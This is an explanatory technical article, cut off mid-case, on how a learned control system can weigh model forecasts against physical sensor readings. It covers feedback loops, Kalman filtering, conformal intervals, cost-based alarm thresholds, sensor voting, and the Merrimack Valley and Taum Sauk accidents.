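# When an AI operator's forecast contradicts physical sensor readings

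## Forecasts, measurements and limits in a controlled process

An AI operator is a learned system that chooses or recommends control actions for a physical process, such as a power grid, a refinery or a cooling plant. It uses forecasts, which are values that a model predicts, and readings, which are values that sensors report. Its actions must respect engineering limits, which are bounds on pressure, temperature, level, voltage or current based on what the equipment can withstand. Usually a forecast and a reading of the same quantity roughly agree, and the process is well within its limits. Sometimes the forecast and the reading conflict, and the operator has to act before anyone can find out why.

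A pump fills a storage tank ten metres tall, and a unit downstream draws from it at a steady rate. With the pump at half speed, the level stays constant. At full speed it rises by ten centimetres a minute, and with the pump off it falls at the same rate. A model forecasts a level of 5.0 metres by adding up the flows in and out since the last check, but the level sensor reads 9.2 metres. The operator has to set the pump now. If the reading is right, running the pump at full speed will make the tank overflow in eight minutes. If the forecast is right, switching the pump off will empty the tank in fifty minutes, and the unit downstream will lose its supply.

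### How a control loop works

The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the basic control loop. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the plant's staff want, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command. The process changes, the sensor measures it again, and the loop repeats. In the tank, the setpoint might be 5.0 metres, and the actuator is the pump's motor.

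Acting on readings in this way is feedback, and it works without a diagnosis. A leak, a blocked outlet and a bad estimate of the draw all produce a gap between reading and setpoint, and the controller can close the gap whatever the cause. However, it responds only after the level has moved. Feedforward acts on a forecast instead. If the production plan has the downstream unit doubling its draw at noon, the controller can speed up the pump at noon, before the level drops. Without feedback, feedforward is an open loop, NIST's term for control by established settings, so a pump running to a timetable will not adjust even if the tank overflows.

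Many controllers combine the two. A simple version for the tank is

pump speed = speed that should match the draw + K × (setpoint − reading)

where K fixes how strongly the controller reacts to each metre of error. The first term is feedforward and the second is feedback. Let the matching speed be 50% and K be 10 percentage points per metre. With a reading of 9.2 metres the sum is 50 + 10 × (5.0 − 9.2), or 8%, and the pump nearly stops. That is a good answer if the tank really is nearly full. Now suppose that the tank is half full and the sensor reads 4.2 metres too high. The same sum drains the tank, and the loop comes to rest only when the *reading* reaches 5.0 metres, at which point the true level is 0.8. Feedback corrects errors in the process and reproduces errors in the sensor.

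Using the predicted level in the formula instead of the reading only replaces one risk with another. The formula then gives 50%, so the pump speed doesn't change. If the tank is high because the downstream unit has halved its draw and the model's data don't show it, the level rises five centimetres a minute at half speed, and the tank overflows in sixteen minutes.

### Layers, speeds and the place of learned models

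A real plant has many such loops, arranged in layers. Engineers commonly describe these layers with the Purdue model, which numbers them from 0 to 5. Level 0 consists of sensors and actuators. Level 1 holds the local controllers, which are small, rugged computers that each run a few loops. Level 2 contains the supervisory systems and the screens on which people watch a whole unit. Level 3 coordinates a site and stores its data, and levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, where much of the planning happens. A power grid has similar layers spread over a larger area, with a governor on each generator, a control centre above the governors and a schedule for the next day above that.

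Higher layers act more slowly. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes for the lower and supervisory loops, and describes how one loop can supply the setpoint of another. Planning works in hours or days. In the tank, the level loop might recompute the pump speed every second and supervisory software might move the setpoint every few minutes, while a planner decided yesterday how much liquid the site would need today. Higher layers rely more on forecasts because their decisions take effect further ahead.

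CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, have mapped current uses of AI onto these layers. Predictive models are used mostly at levels 0 to 3. Some modern local controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. At higher levels, models check for early signs of equipment failure and make recommendations to operators. Language models are used mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may process data exported from the plant.

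The power grid shows much the same pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (ERCOT, 2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes machine learning for forecasts and for real-time recommendations to control-room staff. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, and that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. One expert told Wilden's outlet, Utility Dive, that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. After an accident at such a utility, investigators would struggle to tell whether the system had followed a forecast or a sensor reading.

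Suppliers are also building learned models into control systems. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a press release from the Japanese manufacturer, announces AI functions for control and estimation as a standard part of CENTUM, its plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) reports a similar announcement, for a named customer, Borouge International. Both announcements come from sellers, so they are better evidence of what a plant can buy than of how well it works. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) describes public funding for similar work, with the US Department of Energy also supporting AI tools that manage grid operations and assist operators in real time.

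How directly a model can control a process depends partly on its speed. A small pre-trained network can answer within a control cycle, but a large language model generally cannot. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) gives the language model the role of a slow supervisor. It changes setpoints, constraints or controller settings every few seconds to minutes, while a fast conventional loop runs underneath at millisecond rates. Between calls, the last settings stay in force. In their notation, a call takes τ seconds, so its answer rests on data that are τ seconds old on arrival, and the next answer comes at least τ seconds later. Just before an update, the fast loop is therefore using settings based on data at least 2τ seconds old. If τ is thirty seconds, that is at least a minute. In a minute the level of the tank moves by at most ten centimetres, but grid frequency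 can go from normal to dangerous in a few seconds.

The fast loop does not correct a supervisor's mistakes either. If the supervisor picks a bad setpoint, the loop brings the process to it quickly and accurately. Du and Chan therefore propose passing the language model's outputs through a safety filter, software that changes a proposed action only as much as needed to keep the process within its limits.

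### Forecast, reading and limit

In the tank example, 5.0 is the level expected from a model and some earlier data. It is a forecast even though it concerns the present, because nobody has measured it. The 9.2 is an instrument reading. Suppose that the tank also has a high-level limit of 9.5 metres. The liquid must not rise above this limit, but the limit does not indicate the liquid's actual level.

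The difference matters when a controller combines numbers. Averaging 5.0 and 9.2 gives 7.1 metres, which may be a poor estimate of the level, and there are better ways to weight the two. Averaging either of them with 9.5 is meaningless, because 9.5 is a limit and not an estimate of the level. New evidence can change a forecast or discredit a reading, but it cannot make a tank wall stronger. Engineers therefore keep certain limits out of the weighing and enforce them with interlocks, which are fixed mechanisms that block an action or shut equipment down.

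A limit does not settle the conflict, though, because both 5.0 and 9.2 are below 9.5. It does set how long the controller has to resolve it, which is three minutes if the reading is right and the pump runs at full speed. A limit also depends on measurement. A mechanism that stops the pump at 9.5 metres has to detect that level, and a false reading can trip it unnecessarily or keep it from tripping.

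### Why neither signal is enough

Slow equipment cannot be run on readings alone. A large steam power station can take many hours to start from cold, so its owner must commit it in the morning to meet the evening's demand, which no sensor can measure yet. The owner has to rely on a forecast, even though it may well be wrong. For the Texas winter storm of February 2021, Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, compares a typical winter peak of 57 gigawatts and an extreme one of 67 with an actual peak of 69.

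Even a fast loop needs a little forecasting, because its measurements cross a network. Du and Chan's model of such a system allows for measurements that arrive late or not at all. A controller whose latest reading is three minutes old has to predict what has happened since. At full speed, the level in the tank changes by thirty centimetres in that time.

A sensor's reading of the level in a tank also relies on a small model. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a height by dividing by an assumed liquid density and by the acceleration of gravity. A sensor calibrated for water will read 4.0 metres when the tank holds 5.0 metres of a liquid four-fifths as dense, even though every component is working correctly. The reading's advantage over a forecast is therefore one of degree: it usually needs fewer assumptions, and it has a physical connection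 to the tank as it is now.

Other errors come from the instrument or its surroundings. Drift is a slow change in calibration, which is hard to notice because each day's reading looks much like the last. Delay means that a reading describes an earlier state of the process. A sensor in the wrong place can give an accurate but misleading reading, as when a thermometer beside the cold-air inlet of a machine hall shows 18 degrees while a rack at the far end overheats. Sensor failure is sometimes obvious because the signal drops to zero or jumps to the top of its scale. A signal that freezes at its last value is more dangerous because it looks the same as the signal from a steady process.

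Forecasts can also be wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of model drift, a loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the training data, and say that changes to a production process can also affect a model's performance. The tank model has a simpler weakness. It adds up flows, so errors in the flow readings accumulate. At half speed the pump supplies ten centimetres of level a minute. A meter that reads this inflow 1% low misses six centimetres an hour, and after three days the predicted level is 4.3 metres too low. An ordinary meter error can therefore produce a disagreement about as large as the one in the example.

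### The four cases

A forecast and a reading can each be right or wrong, which makes four cases. "Right" here means within the ordinary error of the model or the instrument.

| Forecast | Reading | In the tank | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Both give about 5.0 m, and so does a dipstick | Carry on |
| Right | Wrong | Forecast 5.0 m, reading 9.2 m, true level 5.0 m | Keep the pump running and repair the sensor |
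| Wrong | Right | Forecast 5.0 m, reading 9.2 m, true level 9.2 m | Stop the pump and correct the model |
| Wrong | Wrong | Forecast 5.0 m, reading 9.2 m, true level 7.0 m; or both give 5.0 m and the true level is 9.2 m | Find another source of evidence |

With only the numbers 5.0 and 9.2, a controller cannot distinguish between the last three rows. The residual, which is the reading minus the predicted value, shows that something is wrong but not what. To narrow down the cause, the controller needs redundancy, an independent way to determine the same quantity, such as a second sensor that works on a different principle, a pressure reading further down the line, or a person with a dipstick.

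The worst case in the table is when the forecast and the reading are both wrong but agree, because no residual prompts a check. This can easily happen if staff reset the flow model each morning to match the level sensor, since the model then takes on any drift in the sensor. The more the forecast depends on the sensor, the less their agreement shows that either is correct.

The controller can still ignore a true reading and let the tank overflow, or follow a false one and let it run dry. A policy can rule out either error only by accepting the other. A controller that always follows the sensor will never override a true reading, but it will also follow every failed sensor. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US National Academies report that counts grid and refinery control among safety-critical systems, treats safety risk as a function of how often harm occurs and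 how severe it is. By that measure, the right balance depends on the equipment. Stopping this tank's pump for five minutes loses half a metre of level and gives someone time to check, so it makes sense to act on the alarming reading first and investigate afterwards. Doing the same with a pump that supplies water to a boiler would be dangerous, because a few minutes without flow can destroy the tubes.

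## Weighing a forecast against a measurement

The tank's forecast and its level sensor are seldom equally reliable, so a weighted average of 5.0 and 9.2 metres is usually a better estimate than a plain one. It gives more weight to whichever source usually has the smaller error, and a short calculation determines how much more.

### The gain

Suppose that a forecast f and a reading z of the same quantity both have random errors. The typical size of such an error is its standard error, and the square of the standard error is its variance. Let P be the variance of the forecast and R the variance of the reading. Pei, Fussell and colleagues (2017), in *An Elementary Introduction to Kalman Filtering*, start from a weighted sum of the two values. If both values are 5, the sum should be 5 as well, so the weights have to add up to 1:

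estimate = (1 − K) × f + K × z = f + K × (z − f)

Here z − f is the residual, and K is the gain, the share of the residual by which the estimate moves. (The K in the pump formula was a different constant.) If the two errors are uncorrelated, the variance of the estimate is

(1 − K)² × P + K² × R

The best K makes this variance as small as possible. The derivative with respect to K is 2KR − 2(1 − K)P, which is zero when

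K = P / (P + R)

With that K, the variance of the estimate is (1 − K) × P, which is lower than both P and R. Even a poor instrument therefore improves the estimate a little, if its weight is small enough.

The proof requires that the two variances be known and the errors be uncorrelated. It does not require the errors to follow a bell curve, although Pei and colleagues say many people believe it does. The estimate is right on average only if neither source has a bias, an error that stays the same from one occasion to the next and so does not average out. Resetting the tank's flow model each morning to match the level sensor makes their errors correlated, so the formula counts one piece of evidence twice.

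For example, a power grid might have a forecast load of 120,000 megawatts (MW), with a standard error of 2,400 MW, and a metered load of 126,000 MW, with a standard error of 600 MW. The variances are 5.76 million and 0.36 million, so K is 5.76 / 6.12, or 0.94. The estimate is 120,000 + 0.94 × 6,000, or about 125,650 MW, with a standard error of about 580 MW. It is close to the metered load because the meter's standard error is a quarter of the forecast's.

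Now suppose the model's stated error is only 300 MW, although its real errors are as large as before. P drops to 90,000, K to 0.2 and the estimate to 121,200 MW. If the meter is working properly, that estimate is about 4,800 MW too low, roughly the output of four or five large nuclear reactors, yet its stated standard error is about 270 MW. The model's overconfidence makes the system give the meter too little weight and understate the error in the estimate.

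A meter whose stated variance is too small causes the same problem in the other direction. If the true load is 120,500 MW and a scaling fault has added 5,500 MW to the meter reading, a gain of 0.94 carries nearly all of that error into the estimate. The formula for K does not prevent this, because it uses only the two variances and not the size of the residual. The stated standard error doesn't depend on the residual either, so it would be 580 MW even if the forecast and the meter were 60,000 MW apart.

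For that reason the formula cannot settle the case of the tank. With a standard error of 0.4 metres for the forecast and 0.1 for the sensor, it gives a level of 8.95 metres, nominally accurate to about ten centimetres. But errors of that size would normally produce a residual of about 0.4 metres, and the actual residual is 4.2. At least one of the two sources is not working as its variance describes, and until someone finds out which, the 8.95 figure is unreliable.

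### The Kalman filter

A controller has to make this calculation again and again while the process changes. Kalman (1960), in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*, gave the standard method, which engineers now call the Kalman filter. As Welch and Bishop (1995) explain in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, it alternates between two steps. The predict step moves the last estimate forward in time, and the update step corrects it with a new reading. For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the equations are:

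| Step | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | Move the last estimate forward with the model and the control action | x⁻ = a·x + b·u |
| | Carry its variance forward and add the model's own error | P⁻ = a²·P + Q |
| Update | Compare the predicted variance with the sensor's | K = P⁻ / (P⁻ + R) |
| | Add the share K of the residual | x = x⁻ + K·(z − x⁻) |
| | Reduce the variance | P = (1 − K)·P⁻ |

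x is the estimate, u is the control action, and a and b describe how the process responds. Q is the variance that model errors add in each step, and the minus sign marks a value from before the new reading. With many quantities and sensors, the symbols stand for vectors and matrices, but the steps are the same.

In the tank, a is 1 and b·u is the net rise in a minute. In this example, the last estimate is 500 centimetres with a variance of 20 square centimetres, and Q is 5. The sensor has a standard error of 10 centimetres, so R is 100. After a minute at full pump speed, the prediction is 510 centimetres with a variance of 25, and the gain is 25 / 125, or 0.2. If the sensor reads 520, the estimate becomes 512 and the variance returns to 20, so the next cycle has the same gain. Welch and Bishop note that the gain settles to a constant value when Q and R are constant, so engineers can calculate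 it in advance.

When readings stop arriving, the filter can only predict, and the variance grows by 5 a minute. If the next reading comes sixteen minutes after the last one, the predicted variance is 100 and the gain is 0.5. The filter therefore gives more weight to a reading after a gap, which is right if the network dropped the missing readings but risky if the sensor was failing.

The filter can also estimate things that no sensor measures. Pei and colleagues give the example of estimating a spacecraft's velocity when only its position is observable. In the tank, a filter can track the draw along with the level. If the measured level is repeatedly below the prediction, the draw is probably higher than the model assumes, so the filter raises its estimate of the draw.

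The weighting depends on Q and R. Engineers can usually find R by taking sample readings before the filter goes into service. Welch and Bishop say Q is harder to find because nobody can observe the process directly. A crude model can still give acceptable results if Q is large enough and the readings are reliable, but the 300 MW model in the load example has a Q that is far too small. Most learned models are nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter handles them by using a straight-line approximation around the current estimate, so its variances are also approximate.

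### Residuals that lean one way

A filter's residuals can be used to check its variances. If P⁻ and R are right, the residual's variance is P⁻ + R. Dividing the squared residual by that variance gives the normalised innovation squared (innovation is another word for the residual), which should average 1 for a single sensor. In the load example it is 36 million / 6.12 million, or 5.9. If the errors follow a bell curve, a value that high occurs by chance about once in 65 readings. For the model with the stated error of 300 MW it is 80, which is too high to attribute to chance.

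Engineers usually average the statistic over many readings or many simulated runs. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) sets out the standard interpretation, in which an average that is too high means the filter is overconfident and one that is too low means it is underconfident. The test is less reliable if the filter automatically discards outlying readings. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the remaining readings give a lower average, so an overconfident filter can pass.

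Squaring also removes the residuals' signs, and those signs can reveal a biased model. An unbiased model's residuals scatter evenly around zero. Suppose the grid's hourly residuals average +1,500 MW over a day. A single residual of that size is ordinary, because the standard deviation is about 2,470 MW. But the average of 24 independent residuals should have a standard deviation of 2,470 / √24, or about 500 MW. An average of +1,500 MW is three standard deviations from zero, so either the forecast is too low or the meter reads too high.

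That sum holds only if the errors are independent, and forecast errors on real grids tend to persist. Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026) found this in day-ahead forecasts for New York in *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series*. A day of one-sided residuals is therefore weaker evidence of a permanent bias than the formula suggests, and it takes a longer run to be sure.

A Kalman filter does not remove a bias in its model by itself. Suppose the tank has a small leak that the model omits, so each prediction adds one centimetre too much. If the estimate is e centimetres too high after one update, the next prediction is e + 1 too high, and the next update reduces that error to (1 − K)(e + 1). The error stops changing when e equals (1 − K) / K. With a gain K of 0.2, the estimate stays four centimetres too high, and the residuals average −5 centimetres. With a gain of 0.05, it stays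 nineteen centimetres too high. More readings do not reduce this error, and it is largest when the model is overconfident, because the gain is then low.

A steadily drifting sensor produces the same run of one-sided residuals as a biased model. The usual remedies treat the whole difference as model error, so they are safe only if there is independent reason to think the sensor is sound.

### Correcting the model

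The simplest remedy is a bias term, which adds the average recent residual to the next forecast. After the day described above, a forecast of 120,000 MW becomes 121,500 MW. This assumes tomorrow's bias will resemble today's. A longer averaging window filters out more noise but responds more slowly when the bias changes.

A Kalman filter can estimate the bias as an additional, slowly drifting quantity that no sensor measures directly. *Interaction Dynamics MPC for Knee Rehabilitation Exoskeletons* (2026) uses this method in a controller for a powered knee brace. The paper's guarantee holds only if the disturbance is constant, the measurements are sufficient to identify it, the filter's estimate converges, and the controller can find an action within its constraints. The controller must also recalculate its steady action to account for the estimated bias.

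Integral action compensates for the model's bias inside the control loop, without an explicit estimate of it. Suppose the tank needs a pump speed of 60% to match the draw, but the model's figure is 50%. The pump formula, 50 + 10 × (5.0 − reading), reaches 60 only when the reading is 4.0 metres, so the level settles a metre too low. Integral action adds a term that accumulates the gap between setpoint and reading. The term grows while the level is low and stops growing when the level is back at 5.0 metres and the term supplies the missing 10%. This works only if the disturbance stays steady long enough for the term to reach the needed value and the pump has spare capacity. The sensor must also be accurate, because integral action reproduces a sensor's error in the tank level, just as the simpler formula does.

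Predictive controllers need a version of this correction too. Each controller simulates the next minutes or hours with a model, picks the sequence of actions that minimizes an objective function, applies the first action, then recalculates with new readings. If the model is biased, the system settles at a steady offset from the setpoint. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2026), in *Offset-Free Data-Driven Predictive Control*, give two conditions for avoiding this offset. At steady state, the objective function must be lowest when the error is zero, and the predictions must be unbiased.

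For linear models, the second condition requires one extra integrating term per measured output, which holds an estimated offset until new readings change it. The offset may not disappear if there are fewer terms, and the readings cannot determine them all if there are more. Engineers sometimes expect the same benefit from a controller that chooses *changes* in its inputs rather than the inputs themselves. Heinze Faro and colleagues call this a misconception, because summing the changes cancels out the differencing.

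Their own controller predicts by combining stretches of recorded data instead of using fitted equations. In simulations, it rejected disturbances about as well as an existing method while solving a smaller optimisation problem. It assumes that disturbances eventually become constant and that the actuators can reach the setpoint, and it excludes processes that accumulate, such as the tank. A sensor that reads 4.2 metres too high gives the same readings as an extra 4.2 metres of liquid, whatever the pump does afterwards. No observer that works from that sensor and the pump speed can tell the two apart.

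Schimperna, Bold and Worthmann (2025), in *Offset-free Nonlinear MPC with Koopman-based Surrogate Models*, apply the idea to a model learned from data. Their controller adds a correction to every prediction and updates it after each step:

new correction = old correction + (measured state − predicted state)

If the model's error settles to a constant, the correction converges to that constant. If the process then comes to rest, it does so at the setpoint. In a simulated oscillator, the uncorrected controller's error stalled near 0.00001, while the corrected controller's error kept converging towards zero. An error that small would matter in few plants, so the test is better evidence that the correction works than that it is needed. Ravasio, Abdulaziz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a velocity form for a class of RNNs*, obtained a similar guarantee for recurrent neural networks,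 which carry information from one time step to the next, and tested their method on a simulated process for neutralising acidity.

The constant-error condition is hard to meet. A load model that runs low every morning and high every evening never meets it, and its correction is always somewhat out of date. The update rule of Schimperna and colleagues also assumes that the controller can measure the full state. The rule applies each residual in full, as if the gain were 1, so on a real plant the correction would include any sensor drift.

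### Intervals for learned forecasts

A bias correction shifts the forecast but does not supply the variance that the gain requires. Many learned models give only a single number, and the error estimates that others provide may be as far off as the 300 MW above. Conformal prediction instead estimates the error by sorting, by size, the model's errors on recent cases outside its training data. With 99 such errors, the 90th smallest is the half-width of a 90% interval around the next forecast.

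Suppose this radius is 3,950 MW for the grid's model. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, their standard error is 3,950 / 1.645, or about 2,400 MW, regardless of the figure the model outputs. Using 2,400 MW instead of 300 MW raises the gain from 0.2 to 0.94.

The interval's guarantee holds if the past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A changing process breaks that assumption. Zhai and colleagues tested 90% intervals for New York's hourly load from 2014 to August 2026, recalculating them every day and shifting each forecast by its median past error. When calibrated on two years of past errors, the intervals contained the true load 89.5% of the time overall, but 83.3% of the time in 2016 and 93.4% in 2019. In 2016, the load therefore fell outside the intervals 16.7% of the time, compared with the expected 10%.

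Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the interval as outcomes arrive. It begins with a target miss rate α, say 0.10, and after each outcome changes the working rate α(t), which sets the width of the next interval:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the working rate adjusts. With γ at 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.100 to 0.082, which widens the next interval. Each success then raises the rate by 0.002, so nine successes cancel one miss. In the experiments in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), the standard method lost its coverage after an abrupt change, and the adaptive method recovered it.

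The method doesn't require exchangeability, but it guarantees less than people may expect from a 90% interval. According to *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026), it controls the average miss rate over a long run, so misses can still cluster. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) compares six online methods on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. Their coverage ranged from 92.7% to 95%, but their longest runs of consecutive misses ranged from one to seven. Seven consecutive misses mean that demand was outside the interval for three and a half hours. One method's average interval width was infinite because at least one of its intervals had no bounds, which makes that interval certain to contain the true value but useless to a controller.

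Recovery takes time as well. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes most existing methods as slow to adapt and proposes judging them by how many steps they need to regain their coverage. The outcomes may also arrive late. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), which applies the method to a learned controller, assumes that the true value becomes available after a delay, for instance one step later. That delay is short when forecasting the next second, but the first correction to a forecast for tomorrow afternoon has to wait until then.

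An interval can also be reliable on average but unreliable when accuracy matters most. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) warns that ordinary conformal intervals may miss systematically at certain hours or in certain market conditions. One response is to give more weight to past errors from similar conditions, as *Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting using Context-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2025) does for renewable output. In that study, an unweighted correction widened the original intervals by about the same amount at every hour, while the weighted one often narrowed them at midday, when they were already wide.

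All of these methods score forecasts against sensor readings. Adaptive intervals therefore protect against an overconfident model but make the estimate more vulnerable to a faulty sensor. If the sensor starts to drift, the forecasts appear wrong and the interval widens. This raises P and the gain, so the estimate moves further towards the faulty readings.

### From estimate to action

A good estimate does not settle what to do, because the two possible errors may have very different costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, M the extra cost of ignoring a true alarm and A the extra cost of acting on a false one. Acting has the lower expected cost when

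p × M > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + M)

Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the tank really is at 9.2 metres. If an overflow would cost $99,000 and a needless five-minute stop would cost $1,000, the threshold for stopping the pump is 1%, so the operator should stop it. Now suppose the same alarm, with the same 20% chance, comes from a pump that feeds a boiler. If an overflow would cost $100,000 and a needless stop would ruin $900,000 worth of tubes, the threshold is 90%, so the pump should keep running while someone checks.

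Weather forecasters use a version of this rule in which protection costs C whether or not the bad event follows, and an unprotected event costs L. Protection is worth buying when the probability of the event, p, is greater than C / L. Suppose the power plants committed for the next hour can supply 126,500 MW and load will hold steady. The earlier estimate of load was 125,650 MW with a standard error of 580, which puts the chance of a shortage at about 7%. If a shortage costs $5 million and extra generation costs $200,000, the threshold is 4%. The expected loss from waiting is about $350,000, so the operator should buy the extra generation, although it will probably be unnecessary. The overconfident model's estimate is 121,200 MW, about twenty of its stated standard errors below the available supply, so the calculated risk is practically zero and the operator doesn't buy extra generation.

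*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which most alarms are false. A damaging frost occurs on one day in 30 and causes a loss of 1 unit, and each day of protection costs a tenth of that. Over 30 days, never protecting costs 1 unit on average, and protecting every day costs 3. At its best setting, a moderately skilful forecast catches a little under half of the frosts and gives false alarms on 8% of the other days. About five in six of its warnings are false, but following them all reduces the average cost to 0.81 units.

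Roulston and Smith (2004) found that a threshold above C / L can work better for users who respond less often after false alarms. An automatic controller keeps responding after false alarms, but people who tire of them may switch it off. Stephenson considers users who care more about avoiding a ruinous month than about the average. A lower threshold is best for them, and it gives false alarms on 23% of the safe days instead of 8%.

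The rule also requires probabilities that match real frequencies, and this match is hard to check for rare accidents. Rarity also limits how many false alarms are worth acting on. Suppose an accident happens once in 100,000 hours, a shutdown costs 1% as much as the accident, and a detector catches nine accidents in ten. Over 100,000 hours, the detector saves about 0.89 of an accident's cost, which equals the cost of 89 false shutdowns, or one every 47 days. If faulty sensors trigger shutdowns more often than that, acting on every alarm costs more than ignoring them all, unless the controller can tell false readings from true ones.

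## Recognising a false sensor reading

Some readings must be false because the process could not have produced them. Software can reject these with no extra equipment. It needs evidence from another source to recognise a false reading that is plausible.

### Checks on a single sensor

A range check rejects impossible values. In the ten-metre tank, readings of 11.3 metres and −0.4 metres must both be false. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) gives the example of a negative voltage magnitude, which grid software can reject before any further analysis.

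A rate check compares each change in the reading with the fastest change the equipment allows. At full speed, the tank's pump can raise the level by 20 centimetres a minute with the outlet shut, so a rise from 5.0 to 9.2 metres takes at least 21 minutes. If the reading made that jump in one minute, the sensor is almost certainly at fault. If the rise took an hour, the check can't show whether the reading is correct. The limit should come from the pump's capacity and not from past readings, because a rare but real event, such as a blocked outlet, can change the level faster than anything recorded in a quiet year. The check also has to allow for gaps in the data, because after forty minutes without a reading, the true level could be several metres from the last one recorded.

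A reading that changes too little can also be false. Real measurements contain noise, so if a reading repeats to the last decimal for ten minutes while the pump runs at full speed, the signal is probably frozen.

A sensor that drifts by a few centimetres an hour passes all of these checks.

### Voting among duplicates

A second level sensor would expose the drift, but if one sensor reads 5.0 metres and the other 9.2, the two readings alone don't show which is wrong. With three sensors, a controller can use the median, the middle value. For readings of 5.0, 5.1 and 9.2 metres, the median is 5.1, while the mean is 6.4. However far off one sensor is, the median stays within the range of the two good readings. In general, the median of 2k + 1 sensors tolerates k failures.

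Voting can also determine when to trip, or shut down, equipment. Suppose each high-level switch has a 2% chance of missing a real overflow and a 2% chance of tripping the pump needlessly, and the switches fail independently.

| Rule for stopping the pump | Misses a real overflow | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two switches | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| Both of two switches | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three switches | 0.12% | 0.12% |

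With two switches, a designer can make one error rare only by making the other more common. A third switch makes both rare.

### When duplicates fail together

These figures hold only if the sensors fail independently. In that case, if each of three level sensors is wrong 1% of the time, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of the failures instead have a common cause, such as a shared power supply or the same calibration mistake, and affect all three sensors at once, the median is wrong about 0.12% of the time, four times as often. Adding two more sensors of the same kind only reduces this to 0.10%, because the common cause affects them too.

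On 13 September 2018, in the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, a common cause defeated two working safety devices. The official investigation is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019). Fourteen stations fed the local gas network, reducing the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. Each station had two regulators in series, one of them a backup. A small pipe called a sensing line connected each regulator to the gas main, and the regulator opened further when the pressure in that main fell.

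The gas company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. Shortly before 4 p.m. a crew closed off the old main, following its work plan. Half a mile away, at the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines of both regulators were still attached to the old main. As the pressure in that main fell, both regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into the pipes that supplied homes. The resulting fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

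Tests after the accident found no defect in the regulators. They had responded correctly to the actual pressure in a pipe that no longer supplied anyone. Comparing the two regulators' readings would not have revealed the problem, because they agreed. The NTSB calls this a common mode failure and describes a nearly identical accident in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

Gauges elsewhere on the network showed the real pressure. The company's monitoring centre in Ohio received a high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. and another from a second site a minute later. But the centre could not control the regulators remotely, and a technician at the station did not reduce the flow until about 4:30. An independent reading could have prevented the accident only if it had automatically triggered a valve. The NTSB lists relief valves and temporary slam-shut valves, which close when the pressure is too high, among the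 safeguards the company could have used.

At the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri, the common cause was how the sensors were mounted. The plant pumped water to a hilltop reservoir and later released it to generate power. The reservoir had no spillway, so only instruments and the people watching them could prevent an overflow. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports an investigation of the 14 December 2005 overflow for the federal regulator.

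Three pressure sensors hung deep in the reservoir inside plastic pipes, and the control system averaged their readings to get the water level. Anchor bolts would have pierced a new liner, so the pipes were not fixed to the reservoir wall. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upwards. A pressure sensor raised by one foot has one foot less water above it, so the displaced sensors all read low. Neither averaging the readings nor taking their median removes an error that all the sensors share.

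Staff had several warnings. In late September they saw water within four inches of the top of the wall. One sensor was reading a foot higher than the other two, so they dropped it from the average. The other two agreed, but one employee judged that their average was still 0.4 feet too low, and a colleague added that amount as a correction. In October staff noticed that the pipes had moved, and they lowered the pumps' automatic stopping points by two feet.

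By December the error was larger than that margin. On the morning of the 13th the sensors showed an elevation of 1,591.7 feet, while a separate pressure gauge in the power station below showed 1,595.9. The two had agreed closely the previous winter. The gauge was less precise and gave a usable level only when the pumps and turbines were idle. But after the water had dropped ten feet, the gap was still 4.2 feet, as expected if the sensors had moved. That evening the level shown by the sensors stayed flat for twelve minutes while two pumps ran, although the pumps should have raised it by about two feet.

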